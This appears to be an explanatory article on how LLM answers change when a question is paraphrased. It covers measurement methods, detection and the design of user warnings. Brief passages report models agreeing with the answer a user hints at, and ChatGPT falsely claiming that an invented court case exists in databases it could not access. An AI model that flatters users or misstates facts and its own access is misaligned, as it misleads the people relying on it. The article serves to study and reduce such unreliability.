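# Warning users that an AI answer depends on how the question was worded

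## What wording sensitivity is and what a warning should change

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, builds its answer from the text in front of it, including the exact wording of the user's question. Two people who want the same fact but ask in different words therefore sometimes get different answers. Wording sensitivity is the tendency of a model's answer to change when someone paraphrases a question, which means rewording it without changing its meaning or its correct answer. Someone who asks only once can't tell from the answer what a paraphrase would have produced. A wording warning is a message saying that the answer changes, or may change, with the phrasing of the question. The most useful wording warnings are about one particular answer, unlike a generic disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes", which appears under every reply.

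*An AI Odyssey, Part 2* (2026), a post on John D. Cook's blog, describes an everyday case. Two colleagues were working on a project that used OpenAI's API, which lets other programs send requests to the company's models. One suggested that a request might get a more accurate answer if it made the model do more reasoning. The other asked ChatGPT whether a request could do that, and the answer was no. The first colleague then asked ChatGPT essentially the same question from a separate account, and the answer was yes, through OpenAI's Responses API. Either colleague, asking alone, would have received a plain answer and had no reason to doubt it.

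### Why two askings can disagree

The post offers several explanations for the contradiction without choosing one, and readers can't determine the cause because it gives neither prompt word for word. Wording is the obvious explanation, but to show that wording alone changes an answer, a tester has to keep everything else the same. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They had a model paraphrase test questions and discarded paraphrases that were too close to the original text. They kept only those that a model judged to ask for exactly the same information as the original, and where each version implied the other. Human annotators then compared about 1,250 pairs and agreed in 92 to 98% of cases that the two questions asked the same thing. The researchers also turned off the randomness in how a model picks its next word. Even so, in the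 worst case, answers switched between right and wrong for more than a fifth of the questions. The few pairs on which annotators disagreed may explain a little of this, but not most of it.

Outside the laboratory that random element is usually on, and it produces disagreement by itself. Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, collected 719 hypotheses from business-research articles and asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each was true. In the 2025 round, which used the small model GPT-5 mini, 72.9% of the hypotheses got the right verdict all ten times, 13.9% got the wrong verdict all ten times, and the remaining 13% or so got a mixture. A user who reworded one of those questions and saw the verdict flip could wrongly blame the wording for a change caused by sampling randomness. Some variation remains even without the random element. *An AI Odyssey, Part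 2* lists rounding differences in the hardware, near-ties between candidate words and unannounced changes of model among its sources. Attributing a change to wording therefore requires first knowing how much the answer varies when the wording stays the same.

The two colleagues also used different accounts. ChatGPT lets users store standing instructions about who they are and how they want it to respond, and these, like earlier turns of a conversation, can affect later answers considerably. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft synthesis of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, describes an early experiment in which more than 90% of a model's answers to philosophical questions matched views that users had mentioned when introducing themselves. The models in that experiment are now old, but picking up cues from text unrelated to the question is not specific to them.

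Both answers may also have been right. The "yes" in the second reply applied only to one particular interface. If the first reply was about a different interface, the question was ambiguous and the two replies answered different questions. Making the model more consistent would not fix this. The user has to say which interface they mean, or the system has to ask.

Leading questions are harder to classify. "Can I make the model reason more?" and "I'm right that you can't make the model reason more, aren't I?" have the same correct answer, so they are paraphrases by the definition above. But the second also reveals the answer the user hopes for, and models tend to agree with it. Cicek and colleagues found something similar. In 2025, ChatGPT gave the right verdict only 16.4% of the time on hypotheses that the original research had failed to support, compared with 80% overall. They interpret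 this as a tendency to confirm whatever the user states. It could also be a sensible guess, since most published hypotheses are supported. Their prompts also expressed no hope for either answer, so the finding is at best suggestive about leading questions.

| Cause | What differs between the two askings | A test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Only the phrasing | Paraphrases disagree while repeats of each phrasing agree |
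| Sampling randomness | Nothing the user can see | Repeats of the identical question disagree |
| Settings or context | Account, chat history, model or tools | The same words get another answer in a blank account |
| Ambiguous question | The reading that the answer assumes | Each answer is correct under one reading |
| Leading question | A hint of the hoped-for answer | The answer follows the hint when the hint is reversed |

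The distinctions matter because a warning implies a remedy. A warning that attributes the problem to phrasing leads users to rephrase the question, which is poor advice if the cause is their account settings and wasted effort if the model's answer would have varied anyway. Still, an answer that varies deserves some doubt whatever the cause, and a warning that names the wrong cause may be better than no warning.

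### Trust, reliance and the usual experiment

Researchers who study how people use automated advice distinguish trust from reliance, and most no longer say that a warning should make people trust the system less. Trust is an attitude, usually measured by questionnaire. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a willingness to be vulnerable that rests on good expectations of the other party. Reliance is what a person does with a given answer. Someone in a hurry, for example, may act on an answer from a system they don't much trust, because checking would take longer. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of risk messages in health information seeking, cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty change how much people rely on an AI system without changing how much they trust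 it.

*From Text to Trust* (2025) measures overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person accepts, and underreliance as the share of its right answers that the person rejects. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones, which requires some way of telling them apart.

In most experiments on the subject, participants answer a question unaided, see an AI system's answer, and then keep or change their own. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used this sequence. Four, including some of those 20, showed participants the AI's answer from the start.

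Researchers need a participant's unaided first answer to judge reliance. When the AI and the participant's final answer are both right, their agreement is strong evidence of reliance if the participant began with the wrong answer and switched, but no evidence of it if the participant had the right answer all along. About half of the reviewed studies therefore use two measures based on the first answer. One is how often people switch when they began wrong and the AI was right. The other is how often people keep their answer when they began right and the AI was wrong. Cruder measures, such as how often people agree with the AI or change their minds after seeing its advice, cannot distinguish good judgement from mere compliance. Trust ratings cannot either, and Raees and Papangelis note that people may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

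Results from this design may not fully apply to a wording warning. People mostly consult a chatbot because they don't have an answer yet, so the less common version of the design, which gives advice from the start, is closer to real use. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, often for tasks they had no stake in, and seven studies simulated the AI. The design also needs an answer key. On health questions, where appropriate reliance is hard to define and score, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* instead examines how confident people are that they can tell when to rely on the model.

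Passi and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Fok and Weld, argue that if an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60% of the time, an unsure person who follows the AI has acted sensibly, even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. On this view, reliance is appropriate when it fits what the person could expect beforehand. This suits a wording warning well, because the warning is meant to revise the user's expectation about one answer. It also means that a user who saw no warning and accepted a wrong answer was not necessarily careless.

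### A hundred answers

A hypothetical example shows how a warning can reduce overreliance and still do harm. A user asks a chatbot 100 yes-or-no questions, and it answers 80 correctly. Because there are only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one. Without a warning, the user accepts 76 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. The user therefore decides 80 questions correctly, counting the four wrong answers they rejected. If the system puts a warning on every answer, the user becomes warier of all of them and accepts 64 right answers and 12 wrong ones. The right-hand column shows a different system, which warns only about answers that changed under rewording. Its figures are based on the assumptions that most of those answers are wrong and that the warning leads the user to reject six more wrong answers and two more right ones than with no warning.

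| | No warning | Warning on every answer | Warning on unstable answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 76 | 64 | 74 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Overreliance | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 20% | 7.5% |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 80 | 72 | 84 |

The blanket warning cuts overreliance from 80% to 60%, but the user gets eight more questions wrong because the AI's right answers outnumber its wrong ones. An evaluator who looked only at overreliance would wrongly call the warning a success. If *a* is the share of AI answers that are right, *O* the overreliance and *U* the underreliance, then the share of correct decisions is *a*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *O*). A warning improves decisions only if *O* falls by more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times the rise in *U*. With *a* at 0.8 that ratio is 4, so the 15-point rise in underreliance would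 have to come with a fall of more than 60 points in overreliance, and the fall is only 20. The ratio rises with the model's accuracy and reaches 19 when 95% of its answers are right.

So a warning has to separate good answers from bad ones, at least most of the time, and a drop in users' trust does not show that it does. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports an experiment in which people answered questions with the help of a language model. When their trust rating was below 5, they showed underreliance of 65.1%, and when it was above 8, they showed overreliance of 56.4%. These are associations, so they do not prove that lowering a person's trust would move that person from overreliance to underreliance. Underreliance fell to 44.4% when the assistant gave supporting explanations to people with low trust, and overreliance fell to 42.4% when it gave counter-arguments to people with high trust.

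A warning may work even if it annoys users, so their opinions of it are also a doubtful guide. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which measures that made people deliberate reduced overreliance even though participants rated them less favourably.

### What a warning has to get through

Between the model's instability and a better decision lie six steps, and a warning can fail at any of them:

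1. The system detects that this answer depends on the wording.
2. It states the fact in a form that matches what it detected.
3. The user notices the message.
4. The user understands it, and does not take it to mean, for instance, that the question was badly put.
5. The user relies less on the answer if it is wrong, without giving up on answers that are right.
6. The user checks the answer in a way that could expose an error.

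The chance that a warning fails grows with each step. If a warning had an 80% chance of getting through each of the six steps, independently of the others, it would get through all of them about 26% of the time.

The final step also changes the results for the hundred questions, where a user who rejected an answer took the opposite one. Suppose instead that the user looks up every rejected answer and that the lookup always settles the matter. With no warning, the user makes 8 lookups and gets 84 questions right. The blanket warning now helps a little, with 88 right, but requires 24 lookups. The selective warning gives 90 right with 16 lookups. The benefit depends heavily on how the user checks, however. Asking the same chatbot the same question again is the easiest check, but it would only have confirmed the mistake for the 13.9% of hypotheses that ChatGPT got wrong all ten times in the test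 by Cicek and colleagues.

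## Measuring and detecting answers that change with wording

Asking a question again in different words can reveal a mistake that the system would repeat if the wording stayed the same. The system can run this check itself before it shows the user an answer. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how often answers change and whether the ones that change tend to be wrong.

### How often answers change

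In their July 2026 study, Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems, and compared the grades of the answers across wordings. They calculated a mismatch rate, the share of questions where the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across all wordings. The highest rate was 23.3%, for a very small model (Qwen3 0.6B) on competition mathematics. GPT-4.1's rate was 13.9% on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions where it got 38% right, and 3.1% on school arithmetic, where it got 94% right. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more stable, though none was completely stable.

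Answers to multiple-choice questions also vary with wording. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models about 53,000 questions, each in its original wording and in five paraphrases. On average, models gave different answers to different wordings of the same question for 15 to 30% of the questions, depending on the test. Most of these models are now old. The researchers had also not yet checked the paraphrases by hand, so some of the variation may come from changes in meaning.

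That range looks worse than the mismatch rates partly because the researchers counted a question as unstable if any one of its six answers differed from the others. The figure therefore rises with every paraphrase added, as Lunardi and colleagues observed. If each paraphrase had an independent 10% chance of changing the answer, five paraphrases would produce at least one change for 41% of questions, and ten would do so for 65%. Someone who reworded the question once would have only a 10% chance of getting a different answer. Counting any disagreement raises GPT-4.1's figure on SimpleQA from 13.9% to 29.7%.

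Newer models seem less sensitive to wording, but the evidence is limited. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but lead other models into error. Among questions it had first answered correctly, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to a single paraphrase in 4.5 to 9.9% of cases, depending on the question set and the version of the paraphrasing model. With five paraphrases, it got at least one wrong in 12 to 26% of cases. DeepSeek-V3, an older model, got a single paraphrase wrong in 23 to 46% of cases. Ordinary users don't choose their words to cause errors, so their rewordings probably cause fewer. These rates also include any errors that repeating the original wording would have produced.

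In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested five models from leading developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on moral dilemmas. Each model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of ten paraphrase pairs. With so few pairs, the uncertainty is about 20 percentage points either way, so the test can't distinguish a very stable model from one that changes its verdict on a quarter of pairs. When Madur sent identical requests three times, verdicts varied on up to 7 of 100 scenarios, so a single changed verdict in ten pairs may not be due to wording.

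None of these studies covers models released in the second half of 2026. If the trend towards stability in larger and more accurate models has continued, current rates are lower, at least on questions that are easy for the models.

### What average accuracy hides

Developers usually publish a model's average accuracy, which can stay the same while many individual answers change. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) paraphrased the answer options of multiple-choice questions. In English, 102 answers went from wrong to right and 149 went from right to wrong. The score fell by only 1.9 points because it reflects the net loss of 47 correct answers. Those figures imply a test of about 2,500 questions, so about one answer in ten switched between right and wrong.

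Faghih and colleagues' most striking example is Qwen3 1.7B, which had a mismatch rate of 23.1% but no change in accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They attribute such results to gains and losses that cancel out, but their grading allows another explanation. On factual questions they graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a switch between the last two doesn't change accuracy. Qwen3 0.6B got 0.0% of SimpleQA right both before and after paraphrasing, yet its mismatch rate was 9.1%, so nearly all of its switches must have been between giving a wrong answer and giving none. Knowing about such a switch would be useful to a user, because one of the wordings led the model not to answer. But these grades don't capture a switch from one wrong fact to another. A system in use also has no answer key, so it has to compare the answers themselves.

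Some researchers doubt that the problem is as large as it looks. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and concluded that rigid answer matching causes much of the apparent sensitivity. A program that looks for an exact string marks a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it unexpectedly. When another language model judged the answers by meaning, the rankings of four open models varied much less between templates, and the average rank correlation rose from 0.31 to 0.92.

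This is a good reason to compare answers by meaning, but it doesn't explain away the flips. Lunardi and colleagues had their models reply with only an option number, which leaves little room for misreading, and the answer still changed for 15 to 30% of questions. Their rankings of models barely changed under paraphrasing, so a stable ranking doesn't show that the answers users get are stable.

### From one question to a flip rate

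To test one answer, a system has a model write several paraphrases of the user's question and discards any that change the meaning. It then gets an answer to each remaining paraphrase, groups the answers by meaning and counts how many disagree with the answer to the original wording.

Good paraphrases are hard to write because a small change in wording can change which answers are correct. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) shows five paraphrases of a question about which Lloyd Webber musical had its US premiere on a certain date in 1993. One replaces "musical" with "creation" and another with "show". Neither change probably matters here, but if the composer had also premiered a requiem that day, the "creation" version would have had two correct answers.

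A paraphrasing model can avoid changing a question's meaning by barely changing its wording, but this defeats the purpose. Yu and colleagues compared several models, using an automatic judge to check whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning. Qwen2.5-3B kept it in only 65% of its paraphrases. Qwen3-8B kept it in 99%, but mostly by staying close to the original text. DeepSeek-V3 did much better overall, keeping the meaning in 96% while varying the wording widely. Even at that rate, if errors are independent, about three in ten sets of ten paraphrases contain at least one that asks something else. The paraphrases therefore need a separate check, preferably by a different model from the one that wrote them. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini both to write and to check paraphrases, so it may have missed its own errors, although their human check found few changed meanings.

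After collecting the answers, the system has to recognise that "2011" and "It happened in October 2011" do not conflict. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a widely used method. A small language model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another compares each pair of answers, and two answers go into the same group if each follows from the other. The comparison is made in the context of the question because "2011" means nothing alone. However, the method may separate answers that differ only in detail. "October 2011" implies "2011" but not the reverse, so the two may be put in separate groups and produce a false flip. If the question asked only for the year, a judge given the question should ignore the month.

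If the original wording gives answer A, and ten paraphrases give A seven times and B three times, the flip rate is 3/10, or 0.3. If the original answer had been B, the same ten results would give a flip rate of 0.7.

Entropy measures how spread out the answers are, regardless of which one the user saw. If *p* is the share of answers in each group, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where the sum runs over the groups. For the ten paraphrases it is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.61 nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed, 0.69 if they split evenly between two groups, and 2.30 if all ten were different.

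The two measures can disagree sharply. If the original wording gave B and all ten paraphrases gave A, the flip rate is 1, while the entropy of the paraphrase answers is 0. Adding the original answer to the pool raises the entropy only to 0.30, which is still fairly low even though no paraphrase produced the answer the user sees. The flip rate is therefore the better basis for a warning about a particular answer. Entropy is more useful for deciding whether the model has trouble with the question as a whole, and it can register a three-way or four-way split, which a flip rate counts only as disagreement.

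Ten paraphrases is a common number in research. *Inv-Entropy* (2025), for example, uses nine plus the original question. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sorted wrong answers by whether any rewording corrected them, and found that about ten paraphrases gave much the same labels as 30 did. Agreement was about 0.8, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is adequate for sorting errors in a study, but ten paraphrases give only a rough estimate of the flip rate for a single question. Three flips in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so reporting "30%" to a user would overstate the precision of the estimate.

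### Separating wording from sampling randomness

So far each wording has had one answer, and a flip could be chance. To find out, the tester asks each wording several times. The entropy of all the answers pooled together measures the total variation. The entropy of the answers to a single wording measures the variation that remains when the wording stays fixed. Subtracting the average of these within-wording entropies from the pooled entropy leaves the part due to wording:

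wording part = *H*(all answers pooled) − average *H*(answers within each wording)

This difference is the mutual information between the wording and the answer. It measures, in nats, how much knowing the wording reduces uncertainty about the answer. The table applies the formula to pairs of wordings whose answers are always A or B.

| Chance of answer A under each wording | Pooled entropy | Average within wordings | Due to wording |
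|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 90% and 50% | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.10 |

In the top row, the two wordings always give opposite answers, so wording accounts for all of the variation. In the middle row, each wording gives each answer half the time, so rephrasing the question has the same effect as asking it again in the same words. Someone who saw only the pooled answers could not tell these two rows apart. The bottom row has the same 70/30 split overall as the ten paraphrases above, but only about a sixth of its entropy comes from wording.

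*This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a same-wording baseline can change the estimated effect of wording. The researchers gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatments in positive and negative terms, such as how effective or how ineffective a treatment is. The models' conclusions agreed for 72.0% of these pairs. Without a baseline, wording would seem to explain the 28% that disagreed. But when the researchers asked the positive version twice, the conclusions agreed only 76.2% of the time, so changing the framing added about four percentage points to an existing disagreement rate of nearly 24%. Those four points are not purely an effect of neutral rewording, because some questions mentioned what a friend or doctor had said, and models tend to follow such hints. The researchers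 also had no baseline for the negative version, and answers to it may vary more even when the wording stays the same.

Small samples bias the subtraction. If each wording gets one answer, the within-wording entropy is always zero, so the formula counts all the variation as an effect of wording. Two answers per wording are not much better. If two wordings each split evenly between the same two answers, the true wording part is zero, but asking each wording twice gives 0.19 nats on average.

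*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with a different measure of spread, based on numerical representations of the answers. It calculates that even if a model ignores wording completely, wording will appear to account for 50% of the variation in its answers when each wording gets two answers, and about 17% when each gets six. On trivia questions, Llama 2-Chat, a 2023 model, scored 53.5% with two answers per wording, barely above the 50% baseline, but 38.0% with six, more than double the 17% baseline. A tester can also estimate the spurious share directly by repeatedly shuffling the answers among the wordings and recalculating. Only a result well above the shuffled results is good evidence that wording matters.

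Turning off the model's randomness, as Faghih and colleagues did, makes most of the repeats unnecessary, but it exaggerates the effect of wording when two answers are nearly tied. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 51% under one wording and 49% under another. With the randomness off, the answer flips from A to B, and the wording part of the formula is 0.69 nats. With it on, as is usual in a chatbot, the two wordings produce almost the same mix of answers, and the wording part is about 0.0002 nats. Flip rates from such tests therefore don't directly measure what users would see, although they do identify questions on which the model's answers are nearly tied.

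Even when wording accounts for much of the variation in answers, the model may not be at fault. Taparia and colleagues mention a trivia question about Walter Matthau's first movie, which could mean his first credited role or his earliest appearance on screen. Faithful paraphrases keep the ambiguity, and each may nudge the model towards a different reading. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) has a model write clarified versions of the question, which can show whether the answers differ because the question is ambiguous or because the model is sensitive to wording.

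### Unstable answers and wrong answers

A warning that an answer depends on wording can be accurate even when the answer is correct. But the warning will improve decisions only if answers that change with wording are wrong more often than stable ones. Researchers usually test this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A detector that does no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

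Using paraphrases in this way took hold in 2024. In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang and Chen (2024) estimated how sure a model was by rephrasing a question several times and measuring how similar the answers were. They also offered rules for rephrasing simple enough for people to memorise, and they report significantly better calibration than their baseline. *SPUQ* (2024) describes an automatic method that varies both the wording and the model's randomness. It compares three ways of altering a prompt without changing its meaning, of which paraphrasing gave the best calibration in more than half of the test cases.

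Paraphrases require extra model calls, so they should be compared with using the same number of calls on the original wording. Cox and colleagues ran this comparison with GPT-3.5. Six answers to one wording of each trivia question gave an AUROC of 0.756, using entropy over groups of answers. Six answers to six different wordings gave 0.803, about as good as 12 answers to a single wording. On a harder set of real search questions, the gain was much smaller, from 0.602 to 0.620.

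The advantage is less clear with more recent models. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that need only a model's visible output. On three sets of open-ended questions and four models, SPUQ averaged 0.776 and Inv-Entropy 0.756. Two methods that repeat the same question did about as well. Semantic entropy, the measure from *Semantic Uncertainty*, scored 0.761, and SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether repeated answers support the original one, scored 0.783. Each method used five answers per question.

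The averages hide a difference between models, however. For GPT-5-mini alone, SPUQ averages about 0.77 across the three sets and semantic entropy about 0.72, and both paraphrase methods score higher than all nine methods that repeat the question. Taparia and colleagues found a similar contrast on trivia questions. For the larger Gemma 3 27B, disagreement across paraphrases predicted errors better than disagreement across repeats (0.761 against 0.636), while for the smaller Llama 3 8B, repeats were slightly better. Stronger models may tend to give the same answer each time a wording is repeated, which would make repeating the question less informative, but two comparisons are not enough to establish this.

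A system that only needs to find errors can use a single query. In Wang and Zhang's tests, asking a model once to list several candidate answers with probabilities scored 0.771, almost the same as SPUQ with its five answers. But that method can't show that an answer changes with wording. To tell users that it does, the system must first have tried other wordings.

The results were much worse on arithmetic. Taparia and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.334 for Gemma 3 27B on school mathematics problems, meaning its wrong answers were more stable than its right ones. They interpret this as a sign of confident but faulty reasoning. The figure may be unreliable, though, because they counted an answer as correct if its text overlapped enough with the reference answer, which is a poor test of whether a sum is right.

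### The same wrong answer every time

The most serious limit of paraphrasing as a check is that a model can be consistently wrong. In an extreme case, the 2026 study *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* put 200 medical exam questions to Gemma 2, a small open model, in five prompt styles. The model chose the same wrong option all five times on 77 questions (38.5%). A system that took agreement as a sign of safety would have passed all 77 answers.

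Kim and colleagues classify errors in a way that reflects this limit. They call a confident wrong answer a semantic illusion if some rewording, change of instruction or change of sampling settings produces the right answer, and a confabulation if none does and the model never expresses doubt. They re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or reducing errors and found that the detectors had trouble with confabulations. A paraphrase test can still catch a confabulation if the model invents a different falsehood each time, but not if it repeats the same one.

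Even errors that rewording can correct are easy to miss. Among the semantic illusions, a median of only 17% of the 30 paraphrases produced the right answer with the Gemma model tested, and 13% with the Llama model. At 13%, five paraphrases would all produce wrong answers about half the time. If those wrong answers agreed with one another, the model would look stable.

Some wrong answers are stable because they are based on associations the model learned. For instance, a model may give the city where a scientist famously worked as the scientist's birthplace. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates these errors from errors with little connection to what the model knows about the subject. The researchers asked each question five times in the same words and measured how consistent the answers were. When consistency was used to detect errors, the AUROC was about 0.84 for the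 unconnected errors and only 0.62 for those based on learned associations. The researchers did not test paraphrases, but a strong association would probably lead to the same wrong answer when the question is reworded.

A stable answer is also more reassuring from some models than from others. Lunardi and colleagues found that among models with more than about 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51. The weakest models in their study may explain much of this negative correlation. Several have almost identical scores on all six tests, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model would get such scores if it picked the same option number every time, which would also make it perfectly consistent.

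### What an alarm would catch

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a moderately good detector flags every answer whose flip rate exceeds some threshold. It might flag 60 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 150 flagged answers, 40% are wrong, four times the overall rate of 10%. Most flagged answers are still right, so the flag is a reason to check an answer but a poor reason to reject it. If these were yes-or-no questions and the user took the opposite of every flagged answer, the user would correct 60 errors and introduce 90. Another 40 wrong answers are not flagged, so an unflagged answer still has a 4.7% chance of being wrong, about half the overall rate.

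These figures are not pessimistic, because a binary alarm with these rates has an AUROC of 0.75, close to the averages that Wang and Zhang report for paraphrase methods. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but increase missed errors.

The alarm is less informative when the model is more accurate. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers were wrong and the alarm still caught 60% of wrong answers and flagged 10% of right ones, it would flag 12 wrong answers and 98 right ones, so only 11% of the flags would mark an error. Better models may also flip less often on answers they get right, which would help, but a developer can't assume that a threshold chosen for one model will suit the next. The wording of the message also affects whether the 90 or 98 flags on right answers count as false alarms. If the message says only that the answer changes with wording, and the paraphrases were sound,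 it is correct in every case, though users may still take it to mean that the answer is wrong.

### Cost and delay

With ten paraphrases, a system needs one request to write them, up to ten to check their meaning, and ten to answer them, in addition to answering the user's original question. Comparing every pair among the 11 answers takes 55 comparisons, or only ten if the system just compares each new answer with the original. A small model can do these comparisons with little compute. *Semantic Uncertainty* notes that each one took less time than generating a single word fragment with the paper's main model. Generating the answers takes more compute, and repeating every wording five times to separate the effect of wording from chance raises the number of answers from 11 to 55.

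The system can generate these answers simultaneously, so the delay need not grow as fast as the amount of computation. It can also show the first answer at once and add a warning later, although by then the user may have read the answer and left. The extra computation may be tolerable for a short factual question, but ten more runs are much harder to justify when the model searches and reasons for several minutes.

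A system could save money by starting with two or three paraphrases and adding more only if the answers disagree, though this would miss some unstable answers. Or it could test only questions on subjects such as medicine or law. Alternatively, a developer could measure flip rates for different kinds of question in advance and attach a warning to the unstable kinds. This adds almost nothing to the cost of each answer, but the developer can only warn users that answers of this kind often change with wording, because nobody has tested the particular answer they see.

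## Forms a wording warning could take

The trigger for a wording warning limits what the developer can claim in it. The developer also has to decide how specific the message is, where and when it appears, whether it interrupts the user, and what action it offers.

A traveller asks a chatbot, "Can I pack a power bank in my checked suitcase?" and gets the answer "Yes, as long as it's under 100 watt-hours." This is wrong. Aviation rules ban power banks from checked luggage because lithium batteries can catch fire, and the 100-watt-hour limit applies to cabin bags. The system then tries ten paraphrases. "Is it OK to put a power bank in the suitcase I check in?" also gets a yes. "Do airlines let passengers put power banks in checked luggage?" gets "No, carry it in your cabin bag." Seven of the ten paraphrases get the wrong answer and three get the right one.

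### What triggers the warning and what it can claim

The simplest system shows the same notice with every answer, so the notice can be no more specific than "Answers sometimes change with the wording of the question." A developer who has tested travel questions in advance can show a stronger warning on that topic: "Answers about airline rules often change with the wording of the question." But users will also see this warning when no rewording would have changed their answer. To tell a traveller whether their particular answer depends on the wording, the system has to test the question they asked.

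Small differences in wording change what the warning claims. "This answer changed when we reworded your question" reports what happened. "This answer depends on how you worded your question" attributes the change to the wording, so the developer first needs to repeat the same wording to rule out sampling randomness. "This answer may be wrong" is closest to what the traveller wants to know, but it is true of any answer.

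A more specific message can also tell the user what to check. Shape of AI, a library of design patterns, recommends notes such as "Check dates for accuracy" over blanket warnings. For the power bank, "Check whether the 100-watt-hour limit covers checked bags" would direct the traveller to the mistake. But the system must first work out how the answers differ, which takes another model call and could introduce another error.

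### Where it appears and what it asks of the user

According to the *AI patterns library* from TechMagic, a software company, AI notices most often appear under the box where users type, as in Microsoft Copilot. Claude's notice appears under the reply, near the copy buttons. TechMagic argues that users will definitely notice a message under the reply, but this is a designer's judgement, not a measurement. Shape of AI advises showing a caveat when the user makes a decision. The traveller may decide hours later, while packing, so the warning should still be there when they reopen the conversation.

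If the system shows its reply before the test has finished, a line such as "Checking other wordings" would give the user a reason to wait. The most forceful design makes the user close a message before reading on. Most of the flagged answers in the earlier example of 1,000 were right, so this design would mostly interrupt people who had correct answers. That might be acceptable for questions about drug doses but is hard to justify for ordinary ones.

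The software developer Simon Willison argued in 2023 that a one-sentence warning in a footer was far from enough. ChatGPT had told a user that an invented court case "does indeed exist" and was in legal databases, which ChatGPT could not access. Willison proposed showing tips inside the conversation when they were relevant.

People also prefer notices that suggest a specific action. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) showed 1,503 people in the United States hypothetical notices and let them highlight words they found helpful or unhelpful. Respondents disliked general warnings about mistakes and were more favourable to guidance on checking results and giving feedback. Since 70% already thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, most of them would have learned little from a general warning. The May 2025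 survey measured opinions of the notices, so it can't show which ones lead people to check.

### One question, six warnings

The six forms below all concern the wrong answer about the power bank.

| Form | Text on the screen | What the traveller learns | Likely misreading | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed footer | "Answers can change with the wording of a question. Check important information." | Chatbots have this weakness | It doesn't affect this question | Almost none |
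| Sentence in the answer | "Yes, as long as it's under 100 watt-hours, but some rewordings of your question got a different answer." | This answer is unstable | Routine caution, or doubt only about the figure of 100 | The full test, and a delay before the reply |
| Agreement count | "7 of 10 rewordings gave this answer." | How unstable it is | A 70% chance of being right | The full test |
| Highlighted claim | "Yes" in orange, with a note on clicking: "This part changed when we reworded your question." | Which part is unstable | Orange means false, and everything else is correct | The full test, plus a comparison of each claim |
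| Second answer side by side | "Another wording got this answer: No, carry it in your cabin bag." | What the disagreement is about | The two answers are equally likely, or both acceptable | At least one conflicting answer, and more to read |
| Button | "Ask again in neutral words" | Nothing until they press it, then one more answer | The new answer is a correction | One rewrite and one answer per press |

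When the warning is a sentence in the answer, such as "some rewordings got a different answer", the user can't tell whether any rewordings were tested. A model can write that sentence without a test, just as it can write "I'm not sure" as a stock phrase. The program that runs the test, rather than the model, should therefore add the sentence, and should leave it out when there was no test.

A highlight adds little to an answer with only one claim. It is more useful in a long reply where, say, nine facts stay the same and one date changes when the question is reworded. But long replies can also leave out a fact without contradicting it. If the cabin-bag advice appears in only three of ten replies, the system needs a rule for whether its omission from the other seven counts as disagreement.

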